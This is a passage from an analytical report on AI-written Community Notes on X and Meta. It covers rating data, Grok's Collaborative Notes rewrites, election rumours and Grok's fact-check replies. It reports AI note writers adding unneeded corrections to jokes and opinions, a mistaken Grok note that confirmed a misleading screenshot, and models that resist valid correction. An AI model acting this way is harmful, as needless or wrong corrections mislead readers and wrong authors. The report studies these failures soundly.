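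It is also hard to know whether the AI label led some raters to rate a note lower or higher. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid authorship from three people who compared 100 pairs of health notes, and notes from the paper's best AI system won 87% of the time. However, X's raters had already found half of the human notes in that test unhelpful, so the human notes were easier to beat.

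### Partisan raters and synthetic media

The advantage depends a good deal on who is rating. If *f* is the rater's place on X's viewpoint scale, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right, the version of the model that allows for a note's age gives:

> AI advantage = 0.105 − 0.087*f* − 0.191*f*²

The squared term reduces the advantage for strong partisans on either side, and the middle term reduces it further on the right. The advantage is 0.10 at −0.5 but only 0.01 at +0.5, and it reaches zero at about −1.0 on the left and about +0.55 on the right. A smooth curve like this is least reliable at its ends, so the exact crossing points don't mean much, but the raw averages are clearly lopsided too. A note needs support from both sides to earn helpful status, so an AI writer that gains a lot of approval on the left and little on the right will gain less in helpful status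 than its average rating suggests.

The estimated advantage also varied by topic. It was largest for health and medicine (0.170) and for conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (0.145), where good sources are plentiful. It was 0.113 for politics and elections, and 0.031 for posts about AI-generated content, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI writer had no tool for detecting synthetic images or video, and the researchers suggest adding reverse image search or SynthID, Google's system for watermarking AI output. The writer also declined some posts about AI-generated content for lack of evidence, and people went on to write notes on 73% of them.

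### Sources and tone

In their tags, raters credited the AI notes with better sources and more neutral language. The two groups did cite different sources. Reuters appeared in 7.7% of AI notes and 1.6% of human ones, and the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9% and 0.7%. Human notes linked to posts on X far more often, in 18.7% of cases against 4.2% for AI notes. About 2.6% of the human notes linked to Grok, so some human writers had help from AI. Across all AI writers, R Street found a link in every AI note and in 87.8% of human notes.

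These habits explain only a small part of the AI advantage, which fell from 0.104 to 0.088 when the researchers controlled for length, number of links, reading difficulty, emotional tone and toxicity. Human notes that cited X posts got higher ratings than other human notes, so raters were not simply rewarding famous outlets. Citing X posts may have helped because the original post is often the best proof that a video is old. The preference for Reuters, the BBC and Snopes might also help explain the less favorable reception on the right, where trust in such outlets tends to be lower, but the trial did not test this.

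### Notes that nobody needed

The AI writer's main failure was adding notes where none were needed. Raters tagged AI notes as "not needed" more often than human notes (36.6% against 25.7%). Often the model had corrected a joke, satire or an opinion. R Street found the same complaint across X's AI writers, so the problem isn't limited to one system.

The result is worrying because the developers had anticipated the problem. The writer had instructions to leave alone opinions and jokes that readers understood as jokes. It read the replies to see how people had taken a post, and it was supposed to stay silent when unsure, but it still wrote too many notes of this kind.

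A few things might explain this. The rule about jokes relied on commenters showing that they understood the joke, but replies are often sparse or hostile. Users had requested a note on every post, which suggested that something was wrong with it, though people presumably sometimes request notes on opinions they dislike. The research step also had the model check whether the post was misleading. If a model has just found three solid sources that contradict a sentence, the sentence will look like an error, whatever its author meant by it.

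The later checks offer little protection. A note on the rent-control columnist's joke could pass them all, so the annotator could prevent it only when deciding whether to write a note.

But banning notes about satire would go too far. R Street sorted notes by keyword and found that AI notes in its satire and jokes category reached helpful status 25.9% of the time, compared with 6.6% for human notes. Many of these probably told readers that a story they had taken seriously came from a satire account. The annotator has to judge whether people are being fooled, which is harder than recognising a joke. According to Miller and colleagues, X's own writer now instructs Grok 4.20 to make a related judgment about whether an inaccuracy is substantial enough that readers would value a note.

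### Helpfulness and accuracy

The trial measured raters' opinions of the notes, which are only indirect evidence of whether the notes were true. The best evidence for trusting the vote is still the study of older notes on COVID-19 vaccines, which found nearly all of them accurate. However, UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that these notes mostly answered obvious misinformation, and the subject has an unusually large body of published research.

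The vote can also stop a bad note, but a false draft can harm an author before anybody votes it down. In October 2025, a proposed note said that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The note was wrong and never won approval, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Screenshots of it spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that he later deleted.

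Wu and colleagues give more reason for caution. They took 634 health notes that raters had found helpful and had GPT-4.1 compare each with its cited sources. The sources were relevant for 89% of the notes, but only 75% of the notes also represented them faithfully. One helpful note rebutted a claim that most vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition, but it linked to a page on heart disease that did not mention the vaccines. The note's conclusion was right even though its source didn't support it, so many notes can be accurate even if many are badly sourced. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over rigour. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the fluency of the notes. If true, it would matter a great deal for language models, which write fluently. The study also used a language model as the judge, although two human experts reviewed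 89 of the failures to work out what had gone wrong.

Low ratings are no better as a guide to falsehood. In the same test, 44% of the notes with unhelpful status had relevant sources and represented them faithfully. Many notes also never get a verdict, and the difficulty of the subject seems to be one reason. For *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) asked 382 people how hard it would be to check the claims in about 2,250 posts on vaccines. Notes on the harder claims were less likely to reach helpful status, which the researchers attribute mainly to raters' unwillingness to check them. If they are right, an AI writer that corrects a plausible falsehood with a careful note and a long technical source will tend to score worse than one that corrects something nobody believed.

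## AI drafts revised on readers' suggestions

When a rater on X marks a note as missing key points, the writer has to guess which points are missing. Collaborative Notes, which X began testing on 5 February 2026, lets contributors explain in their own words what should change. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then rewrite it. X's Keith Coleman described the feature as a way for models to keep learning from contributors, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

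### From request to rewrite

The process starts when a contributor requests a note on a post. At launch, only top writers could do this, and only on posts in English, according to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026). Miller and colleagues explain that a top writer needs at least ten more helpful notes than unhelpful ones and a lifetime hit rate of at least 4%. Suggesting changes required only a "writing impact" of 2, a score that reflects how often a person's own notes have earned helpful status.

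*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happens next. The system collects the post, its replies, any images or video, and any existing notes. Grok assesses whether the post is accurate, checks sources and media, and writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that aren't in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or score badly on a language model's estimate of accuracy. If a draft fails, the system tries again, up to ten times.

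Contributors rate the draft as they would any other note, and can add a suggestion. The bridging algorithm can score the draft once it has five ratings. The system then checks whether the story behind the post has changed, whether to adopt any suggestions, and whether a new version would differ meaningfully from the old one. It fairly readily replaces a note that has unhelpful status, but replaces one that has helpful status only for a very good reason, such as an error. After an update, contributors can see whether Grok adopted their suggestions and why. Each new version counts as a separate note, and the status locks after two weeks without changes.

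Raters still decide which notes the public sees, as Li and colleagues proposed, but Grok selects which criticisms to act on, which determines the text raters judge next.

### What contributors suggested

De and colleagues collected every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Posts averaged 1.8 versions each, so Grok never rewrote its first draft on at least 19% of them. The true share must be higher, since some notes went through seven or more versions.

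Two of the researchers read 100 suggestions to develop a set of categories, and GPT-5.5 then sorted all of the roughly 10,600 suggestions into them. On a fresh sample, its labels for the type of suggestion agreed well with those of two people (Cohen's kappa of 0.78 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

| What the suggestion does | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
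| Challenges a claim in the note | 40.1% | The full clip shows that the speaker meant something else |
| Comments on Community Notes policy, often on whether the post needs a note | 21.4% | "Note not needed" |
| Adds or requests context | 15.7% | Explain the difference between net worth and cash |
| Criticises a source | 7.3% | Wikipedia isn't reliable enough |
| Expresses a value judgement | 6.7% | The note defends a bad person |
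| Objects to AI-written notes | 4.8% | "Stop doing AI notes" |
| Edits the wording or format | 4.1% | Put the sources on a new line |

Almost half of the suggestions (48.8%) contained nothing that anyone could verify, such as a link, a date or a name.

To measure whether suggestions were adopted, De and colleagues gave Grok 4.20 the old and new versions of the draft and the suggestion, along with a prompt from X's published code. A suggestion counted as adopted if the new version reflected it fully or partly, and the model was to answer "no" if in doubt. This produced labels for 7,004 suggestions, presumably those on drafts that had a later version.

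Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the edits to wording or format, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the value judgements. It also adopted factual corrections and requests for context comparatively often, while comments on policy rarely led to a change. The ranking of these categories is probably more reliable than the exact rates, because a Grok model judged whether Grok had followed the advice. De and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's labels with human ones but report no such comparison for the adoption labels.

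### Grok as the judge of its own draft

Someone has to filter the suggestions, and much of this filtering looks sensible. Adding a contributor's opinion of a politician doesn't improve a note, and no rewrite can satisfy a person who wants no AI notes at all. That view has some support outside the system too. A week after the launch, Indicator called the feature the latest sign that AI was taking over a project meant to give users moderation powers.

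The filter is more worrying when the draft is wrong because Grok misread the post. Suppose Grok corrects the rent-control columnist for claiming that the cap caused the fall in permits, and a contributor replies that the columnist never said so. The contributor has no link to offer, because the evidence is the column, which Grok has already misread. A contributor who points out a wrong date is in a much stronger position, since Grok can look the date up.

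"Note not needed" is even harder to act on. In the update step De and colleagues describe, Grok either writes a new version or keeps the old one, neither of which withdraws the note. The system replaces unhelpful notes more readily, so people who vote a note down because the post doesn't need one may soon have another note on the same post to rate. They can keep that one from the public too, but doing so takes more of their time. "Note not needed" was raters' most common complaint about AI notes in the R Street Institute data, so the system should have a better response to it than a rewrite.

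Some evidence also suggests that language models are poor at taking correction, even when it is right. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Whenever a model got one wrong, a second model that had the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer, and the first model tried again, up to ten times. Every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best ended 15 to 25% below that ceiling. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those were wrong.

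These were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Answering questions with a known answer is also rather different from writing notes on political posts. But the feedback in the experiment was nearly always correct, whereas many suggestions on X are wrong or partisan, so Grok has to identify the good suggestions as well as act on them. The models in the experiment also got stuck on different questions, so a different model might accept good suggestions that Grok turns down. As another remedy, De and colleagues propose considering which kinds of suggestion have improved notes in the past, instead of relying entirely on a language model's judgement.

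### Whether the rewriting helped

De and colleagues used X's published code to calculate a note intercept for every version. On average, the final version of a note scored higher than the first, and the best version scored higher still. Notes with seven or more versions gained more than those with two or three, although the scores of individual notes often fell before rising again.

The best version's gain over the first is partly automatic, because the highest of several noisy ratings will usually beat the first one even if rewriting achieves nothing. Comparing the final version with the first is fairer, but it has a milder form of the same problem. The system rewrites low-scoring notes sooner, and some of those scored low only because they happened to get harsh raters, so their next score would tend to be higher anyway. To separate this effect from real improvement, X could give some unchanged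 drafts to new raters and see how much their scores rise.

A closer analysis covers 285 rewrites in which Grok adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had a score. Adopting a challenge to a claim was associated with an extra gain of 0.085 in score, a comment on policy with 0.086, and an edit to wording or format with 0.081. These gains are useful given that the usual threshold for helpful status is 0.40. The estimate for criticism of sources, which Grok adopted most often, was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

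The suggestions that Grok accepts most readily aren't clearly the ones that raters reward. Accepting them isn't therefore a mistake, since a better source is worth having even if nobody votes for it. The analysis includes only suggestions that Grok adopted, so it can't show whether the rejected ones would have helped.

Gains were also slightly larger (by 0.037) when the adopted advice came from people who rated many collaborative notes, and slightly smaller (by 0.034) when it came from strong partisans. Collaborative Notes attracted both groups. Their raters had cast an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and were more divided by viewpoint. About 83% had already earned the right to write notes. X's entry rule excluded anyone whose own notes hadn't already succeeded, which limited the number of newcomers even though suggesting an edit is easier than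 writing a note from scratch.

### Why so few reached the public

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes gained helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. Counting each version as a separate note could lower the collaborative rate, because a note that succeeds on its fifth version also counts as four failures, but this can't explain much of the gap. Even if the 1.8% refers to versions, and every successful version was on a different post, only about 3.3% of the posts got a helpful collaborative note.

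The clearest cause is a shortage of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters, counting everyone who rated any of its versions, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones. More than half of the collaborative notes therefore lacked the ten ratings they needed, however good they were. Under the formula from *Needs More Ratings*, a note with five ratings and a perfect average approval of 1 has an intercept of only 1 × 5 ÷ 14, or 0.36, which is below the threshold.

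Rewriting makes the shortage worse because each version starts again from zero. Among posts with at least two versions, only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version came back to rate the second. By the fifth version, 21.7% of them did. Suppose that 20 people rate a single draft and its average approval is 0.60:

> note intercept = 0.60 × 20 ÷ 29 = 0.41

This note passes. Now suppose that Grok rewrites the draft after ten ratings, and that the new version is clearly better, with an average approval of 0.70 from the other ten people:

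> note intercept = 0.70 × 10 ÷ 19 = 0.37

Readers don't see the better note. Collaborative notes that did reach a decision also took longer than other notes to reach one, counting from the first draft, and by then many readers will have seen the post without a note.

De and colleagues suspect that some people avoid these notes because they dislike AI or feel they ought to write a suggestion. Both may contribute, but dislike of AI can't be the whole explanation, because X also labels ordinary AI notes as AI-generated, and those attract more raters.

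How the posts were chosen probably matters more. The Community Writer's filters predict whether people will rate a note or approve of it. A collaborative note needs only one top writer's request, and none of the automatic checks that De and colleagues list makes such a prediction. The 14.1% therefore comes largely from posts and drafts that had already been through a good deal of filtering, while the 1.8% comes from whatever top writers asked about.

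Those posts may also have been harder to annotate. Of the 10,600 posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other note proposed, by a person or by an AI writer. Top writers can write notes themselves, so they may have used requests for posts that would take a long time to research. They may also have used them for posts that hardly anybody had seen, which would explain the figure even if the claims weren't difficult. De and colleagues leave the question open. Subject matter alone doesn't seem to explain why collaborative notes did worse, because they did worse on every topic, though the gap was smaller for fitness, science and technology.

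De and colleagues take the 76.5% as a sign that collaborative notes complement other notes by reaching posts that would otherwise have none. In some cases the draft may instead have discouraged people from writing their own notes, since a top writer who has just received a draft has little reason to write another. Either way, the public benefit has been small so far. Among posts with a helpful collaborative note, 65.9% had no other helpful note, or about 230 posts at most over three months.

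Miller and colleagues still described the feature as a pilot in September and left it out of their evaluation. Coleman had told Engadget in February that, if it worked well, X might offer the same cycle of suggestions and rewrites to outside developers of AI writers. The loss of ratings would then affect their notes too. De and colleagues suggest notifying earlier raters when a note changes and carrying some of the old ratings forward. The algorithm could use the ratings of people who rated both versions to estimate how opinion had shifted, then adjust everyone else's ratings to match. This would work well for a note that gained a better link, but it would be riskier if the note's main claim changed, because the algorithm would count people as approving a sentence they had never read.

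## Election corrections that raters did not approve

Renée DiResta's AI note writer covers US elections, a subject on which raters often disagree. She built it ahead of the November 2026 midterms, after studying voting rumours over several election cycles. The same few rumours recur each time (dead voters, destroyed ballots, suspicious machines), so she hoped a bot could recognise them and draft corrections faster than an overworked county office.

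The bot looks for note requests about US elections and searches for evidence. Several language models then sort the requests, draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before it goes to X's raters because the system is new and "sometimes a bit janky". Her review can stop a bad note before anyone can screenshot it, as happened with the false note about the Boston protest, but it can't ensure that a good note is displayed. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes a similar bot for US politics and publishes every step it takes, so outsiders can see at which step posts drop out.

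### Sources that a bot cannot open

Some election claims are easy to check, such as when polling places close or which identification voters need, but rumours are harder. If a video seems to show a worker mishandling ballots, DiResta's bot has to establish where and when it was filmed and what was really happening. X requires a link to a source, but social platforms and many state and local government websites block automated readers. The bot also cannot search X without paid access, so it often waits for a reporter or fact-checker to repeat an explanation that an official has already given publicly.

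One such explanation appeared in June, after an X user claimed that Los Angeles County had rejected 18,000 ballots, all for the mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt. Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, reported that the county registrar's account replied on X. The registrar said that staff had challenged 9,713 ballots over signatures and found 2,991 unsigned across the whole county, and had told all the affected voters how to make their ballots count. The reply contained most of what a note would need. A bot without paid access could not see it, although anyone reading the thread could.

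Some delay would remain even with better access, because somebody who knows about the incident has to look into it first, and on election night those people are busy counting votes. Some rumours also turn out to be true. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which works with election offices, ran a Rumor Control page that answered viral allegations quickly. CISA had contacts in the places concerned and staff with time to write. A page like that, open to bots, would probably help an election annotator more than a better language model would.

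Free access seems to make X's own AI writers faster, but not more likely to win raters' agreement. They propose the first note on 90% of the posts that another AI bot also annotates, according to an October analysis by DiResta and Indicator's editors. But raters find only about 9% of their notes helpful, counting deleted ones, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers.

### A minute without votes for Spencer Pratt

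After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that an update of 24,000 votes had contained none for Pratt, the main conservative candidate, and cited this as proof of theft. One post with 4.6 million views called it impossible. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traces the claim to a lag in the Associated Press's automated feed. On the night of 3 June, the feed loaded new totals for one group of candidates, including Nithya Raman and the incumbent, Karen Bass. It loaded the totals for Pratt's group sixty seconds later, but somebody had taken a screenshot in between. Over the two steps, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521).

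The county's results and independent logs of the count were both public, and they agreed. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles, reviewed the official records and said that every candidate had received votes in every update.

DiResta downloaded X's data on 10 June and found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts making the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim and eight argued that it was true. AI bots wrote 13 of the notes without human help. None of the 60 reached helpful status, so readers saw no correction under any of the posts.

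NoteTracker, a dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University, separates notes that lack ratings from notes on which raters are deadlocked. It classed nearly all of the notes about Pratt as deadlocked, so a shortage of ratings, which holds back many notes on X, doesn't explain this case.

Grok also made a mistake on the original viral post, where the Collaborative Notes tool produced a note that cited NBC News and Wikipedia and said results showed a batch with no additional votes for Pratt. The screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed, so the note confirmed the image but didn't address the accusation based on it. Later versions of the note were accurate. A filter that checks whether an image matches its source, like the one in X's Community Writer, would not catch this kind of error.

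DiResta argues that people committed to the rumour could effectively veto the notes. If even Trump's own prosecutor couldn't convince the raters, she says, then evidence is no longer the issue. That conclusion goes further than her data. The sources she lists from the notes are the county's results page, a feed from the election-results company Decision Desk HQ and a project visualising the county's data. She doesn't say that any note quoted Essayli. A rater who suspects the county of fraud has little reason to accept the county's own table. A note based on Essayli's statement might have failed too, but it would have been a better test of whether evidence could persuade these raters.

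### A recording about James Talarico

The false claim that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, had been a patient at a mental health facility was harder to refute from records. Talarico made no public appearances from 30 September to 9 October, and his campaign said he had the flu. On 11 October an X user, Nick Sortor, posted a 47-second phone recording as proof that Talarico had been a patient at the Lindner Center of Hope in Ohio. In the transcript that Lead Stories published in *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026), the caller supplies Talarico's name, and a woman at the centre answers that he seems to have left that evening. The centre wrote on X the same day that it had never treated him. Talarico wrote that he had never been to Ohio.

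The centre's formal statement is much better evidence than a short call in which the caller supplied the name, but raters have no public count to check it against. Among fact-checkers, Lead Stories set out what it knew under a question, while Goldin and Bedayn (2026), in *FACT FOCUS*, for the Associated Press, called the posts false. Gore (2026), in *Talarico's Campaign-Trail Absence Sparks False Rumor*, answered the question of whether the claim was true with a plain "No". A flat verdict is justified, but a note might do better to report that the centre denies ever treating Talarico and link to the denial, because even raters who distrust the centre can agree that it issued one.

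DiResta's bot submitted a note on the claim. She mentions it while explaining why accurate corrections often fail on intensely partisan subjects, and this subject was highly partisan. *Elon Musk's James Talarico Smear Blew Up In His Face* (Heer, 2026) recounts how Musk, who owns X, repeatedly promoted the story. Heer also cites a New York Times report that Musk had given at least $10 million to a group backing Talarico's opponent.

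Repetition also made the claim harder to correct. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) reported an analysis that found 605 copied or near-identical posts spreading the claim, but no independent proof that anyone had coordinated them. X initially limits new bots to 10 notes a day, so a new bot would need about two months to write a note for each copy.

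### What Meta's raters approved

Meta's notes also need approval from other users before the public sees them. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. Mantzarlis used a small Claude model to sort them by subject, and agreed with it on 90% of the notes he checked by hand. About a quarter (1,669) concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had once barred its professional fact-checkers from checking. But many of the midterm notes that users approved added unnecessary context or the contributor's opinion instead of checking facts.

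Raters had found all of these notes helpful. Like AI writers on X, Meta's amateur contributors wrote notes that nobody needed, but theirs passed the vote. Agreement across viewpoints evidently doesn't guarantee that a note corrects anything. Harmless background may even pass more easily than a correction, because nobody has a reason to oppose it.

Meta's notes also miss much of what professional fact-checkers would correct. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and labels twice as many posts a day as its fact-checkers did. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, worries that "the claims that matter most, especially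 the polarizing ones, go unnoted".

Contributors may never have proposed notes on most of those posts, so the 3.0% figure doesn't show that the agreement rule caused the problem. What contributors choose to write about also matters. When Indicator looked at X around Election Day in 2024, before AI writers arrived, the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, while many checkable claims, some with millions of views, had no note.

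### The dispute over requiring agreement

The main argument for the rule is that it helps people trust the notes. DiResta has supported Community Notes since 2022 because people who dismiss journalists and officials may accept a correction from a crowd that includes people like themselves. A note that only one party's supporters approved would lose that advantage.

Her Los Angeles data also support the rule, though she makes little of this. The rule kept the eight notes endorsing the false claim off X, along with Grok's mistaken draft on a post with 2.9 million views. A simple majority vote might not have, because posts alleging fraud against Pratt presumably reached many Pratt supporters, who could then rate the notes. On some of those posts, a majority could well have approved a note saying that the fraud was real.

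Critics answer that the rule fails on the subjects where corrections matter most. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, examined a year of X's public data and concluded that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising or harmful content. DiResta says the system works very well for scams, fake images and miracle cures, which no political camp wants to defend. On a stolen-election story, she thinks the vote measures whether people who disagree can accept a note, not whether the claim is true.

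This also affects fairness. X applies the same rule to everyone, but if one side's supporters reject accurate corrections more often, fewer notes will appear on that side's posts than on equally false posts from the other side.

The rule also discourages annotators from covering elections, because deadlocked notes lower a writer's hit rate. If four of an election bot's 100 notes were rated helpful and the rest deadlocked, its hit rate would be 4%, just too low for it to leave X's smallest feed. A bot that wrote about scams could leave that feed more easily.

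Both sides could be right about different claims, and researchers could get much of the evidence needed to judge between them. DiResta worked from the notes and their status histories, but X also publishes individual ratings and the reasons raters selected. Researchers could use these to check why raters rejected the 51 accurate notes. If most of them called the notes wrong or the sources unreliable, that would support her account of a partisan veto. If they complained about wording, or thought no note was needed, they might have approved a better-drafted note.

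Another useful figure would be the share of deadlocked notes that are accurate. In the Los Angeles case, 51 of 60 (85%) were, but DiResta chose a plainly false rumour, so the share in a random sample would probably be lower. Specialists could judge such a sample without seeing which party each note helped or how people had rated it. A result near 85% would mean the rule hides many good corrections, while a result near 50% would give its defenders a strong case for leaving disputed notes hidden.

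The effect of showing these notes on trust is harder to determine and needs an experiment. X could show a random group of readers the deadlocked notes that specialists had judged accurate, marked as disputed among raters, while everyone else saw posts as they are now. It could then compare how many people in each group believed and reshared the claims. Some weeks later, it could test whether the first group still trusted notes on other subjects, such as scams. The results for readers whose own side the notes had corrected would matter most, because the argument for the rule depends on keeping their trust. If they still trusted the notes, hiding the corrections would be difficult to justify.

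Outsiders cannot do even the first of these analyses on Meta's platforms. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, said in March that the company had promised data "on par" with X's, but in early November Meta was still publishing only a dashboard of approved notes.

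## Grok's verdicts when users ask whether a post is true

None of the 60 notes about Spencer Pratt's votes reached the public, but anyone who saw one of the posts could have asked Grok about it and had an answer within minutes. A user replies to a post, tags @grok and asks "is this true?", and Grok answers in a public reply. Nobody rates or approves the answer before it appears.

When a user asks whether "this" is true, Grok has to work out which claim in the post they mean. Someone who writes a Community Note chooses which claim to address. Under the rent-control paragraph, "this" might mean the permit figure, the forecast about landlords, the moral claim, or the hint that the cap caused the decline. A single verdict on all four would tell a reader very little.

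### What people ask and who reads the answers

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, just after X integrated Grok. About 18% of the requests were to check a claim and 37% were for information. Others were to settle an argument, make a joke or edit a picture. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, so most verdicts, unlike displayed notes, probably reach few people besides the user who asked.

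Some people who ask aren't in any doubt. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) presents tagging Grok as a way to correct an author without confronting them directly and being insulted for it. Others ask in order to mock. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of replies that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". A language model classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as not really asking anything. Bobek and colleagues attributed only 9.9% of prompts to humour, but they were classifying every kind of request.

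Grok is much faster than Community Notes. Its median response time in Wack and Warren's data was 59 seconds. When a post users had asked about eventually displayed a note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

It is less clear whether Grok is replacing Community Notes. According to Indicator, the researchers Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project Community Notes activity for the next three months, and found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. But activity was already declining, and three months of data is a weak basis for a projection. Bobek and colleagues compared individual posts and found that those with more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a helpful note. Both results could be right if people who used to write notes now spend their time elsewhere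 on X.

### Whose posts users question

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok and to Perplexity, another company's AI bot, from February to September 2025. Their count of requests has changed between versions of the paper. Indicator reported almost 1.4 million in January 2026, the February version gives 1,671,841, and the September version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, gives 1,555,275, as Wack and Warren cite it. The researchers presumably changed how they separate fact-checking requests from other messages.

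People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, which matches earlier research using the judgements of professional fact-checkers and ordinary people. One company's politics can't easily explain a pattern both bots share, but a difference in rates doesn't by itself show whether the verdicts are fair.

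The bots often disagreed about individual posts. They gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false, so whether the public reply confirmed or rejected the post depended on which bot a reader tagged.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

In the February version, Renault and colleagues compared Grok and Perplexity with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The September version uses 188 posts, which three hired fact-checkers rated as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

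Grok's shortfall has therefore shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4, because its figure rose and the fact-checkers' fell. The earlier figures came from only 100 posts, so either could easily have been several points off, and the newer ones are the better guide.

They don't mean that Grok was wrong 42% of the time, because the fact-checkers often disagreed about what the right answer was. But Grok hadn't reached the highest possible score either. Suppose that all three fact-checkers agreed on 39% of the posts and split two to one on the other 61%. When they split, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so their average agreement is:

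> 0.39 + 0.61 × 1/3 = 0.593

This is the figure in the study. A bot that always sided with the majority would agree with all three fact-checkers on the first group and with two of the three on the second:

> 0.39 + 0.61 × 2/3 = 0.797

If the fact-checkers sometimes gave three different answers, the best possible score would be lower, but still at least 73%. So Grok-3 was about as reliable as one more fact-checker, and clearly less reliable than the panel's majority. The averages also don't distinguish between calling an uncertain claim false and calling a true claim false, though the second mistake is much worse for the author.

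### Accurate posts and the rule against confirming them

Many of the posts that people question are apparently true, though most discussion of AI fact-checking is about catching falsehoods. After removing deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, Wack and Warren had 29,294 queried posts. Grok judged 19,042 of them either true or false, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". Of all the posts it answered, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest.

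These are Grok's own verdicts, so the true share of accurate posts could differ. As a check, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample independently. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Two language models can make the same mistake, but accurate posts would be rare only if the models shared a great many mistakes.

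Community Notes does very little for the people who wrote these posts. Only 3.3% of the queried posts carried a displayed note, and none of those notes confirmed a post. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes classing queried posts as "not misleading", and 60.6% of the ratings on these notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. But the two rules in X's code that grant helpful status apply only to "misleading" notes, so the public never sees a confirming note, however highly raters score it.

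X's reason for this goes back to the Birdwatch pilot. In March 2022 it stopped giving confirming notes any status, because raters often said that the post didn't need a note. It later allowed them every status except helpful, which it says it plans to allow eventually. The original reason looks weak in the data. In 2022, raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 11.2% of their negative ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4% for notes that called a post misleading. X's developer documentation now also lists "not misleading" as an option for AI writers, which R Street Institute had found missing. But the same display rule prevents notes marked that way from informing readers.

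The rule has some merit. Eight of the notes about Pratt argued that the false claim of fraud was true. If their writers filed them as "not misleading", the rule would have kept them hidden from the public even if every rater had approved. Raters also have little time, and a post that nobody doubts doesn't need a note. This second reason doesn't apply to most of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, though, because somebody had publicly questioned every one of them.

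One drawback of the rule is that a contributor who wants readers to see some context must class the post as misleading. Grok judged 152 of the posts with a displayed note to be true. A language model classified the 171 notes on these posts. By its count, contributors called the central claim false in 57.3% of the notes, so Grok and the raters directly disagreed. In another 37.4%, contributors did not dispute the central claim but objected to its framing, added context, updated it or corrected a detail. One of them began by granting that "the core story is true". Some such notes are fair, since an accurate figure can mislead, as the columnist's figure on permits does. But it seems harsh to class a post as misleading over a minor detail.

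Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". The exception is Wisconsin Watch, at 73.7%, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no. Organisations that look for falsehoods will mostly publish corrections, whereas Grok responds to whatever users ask about.

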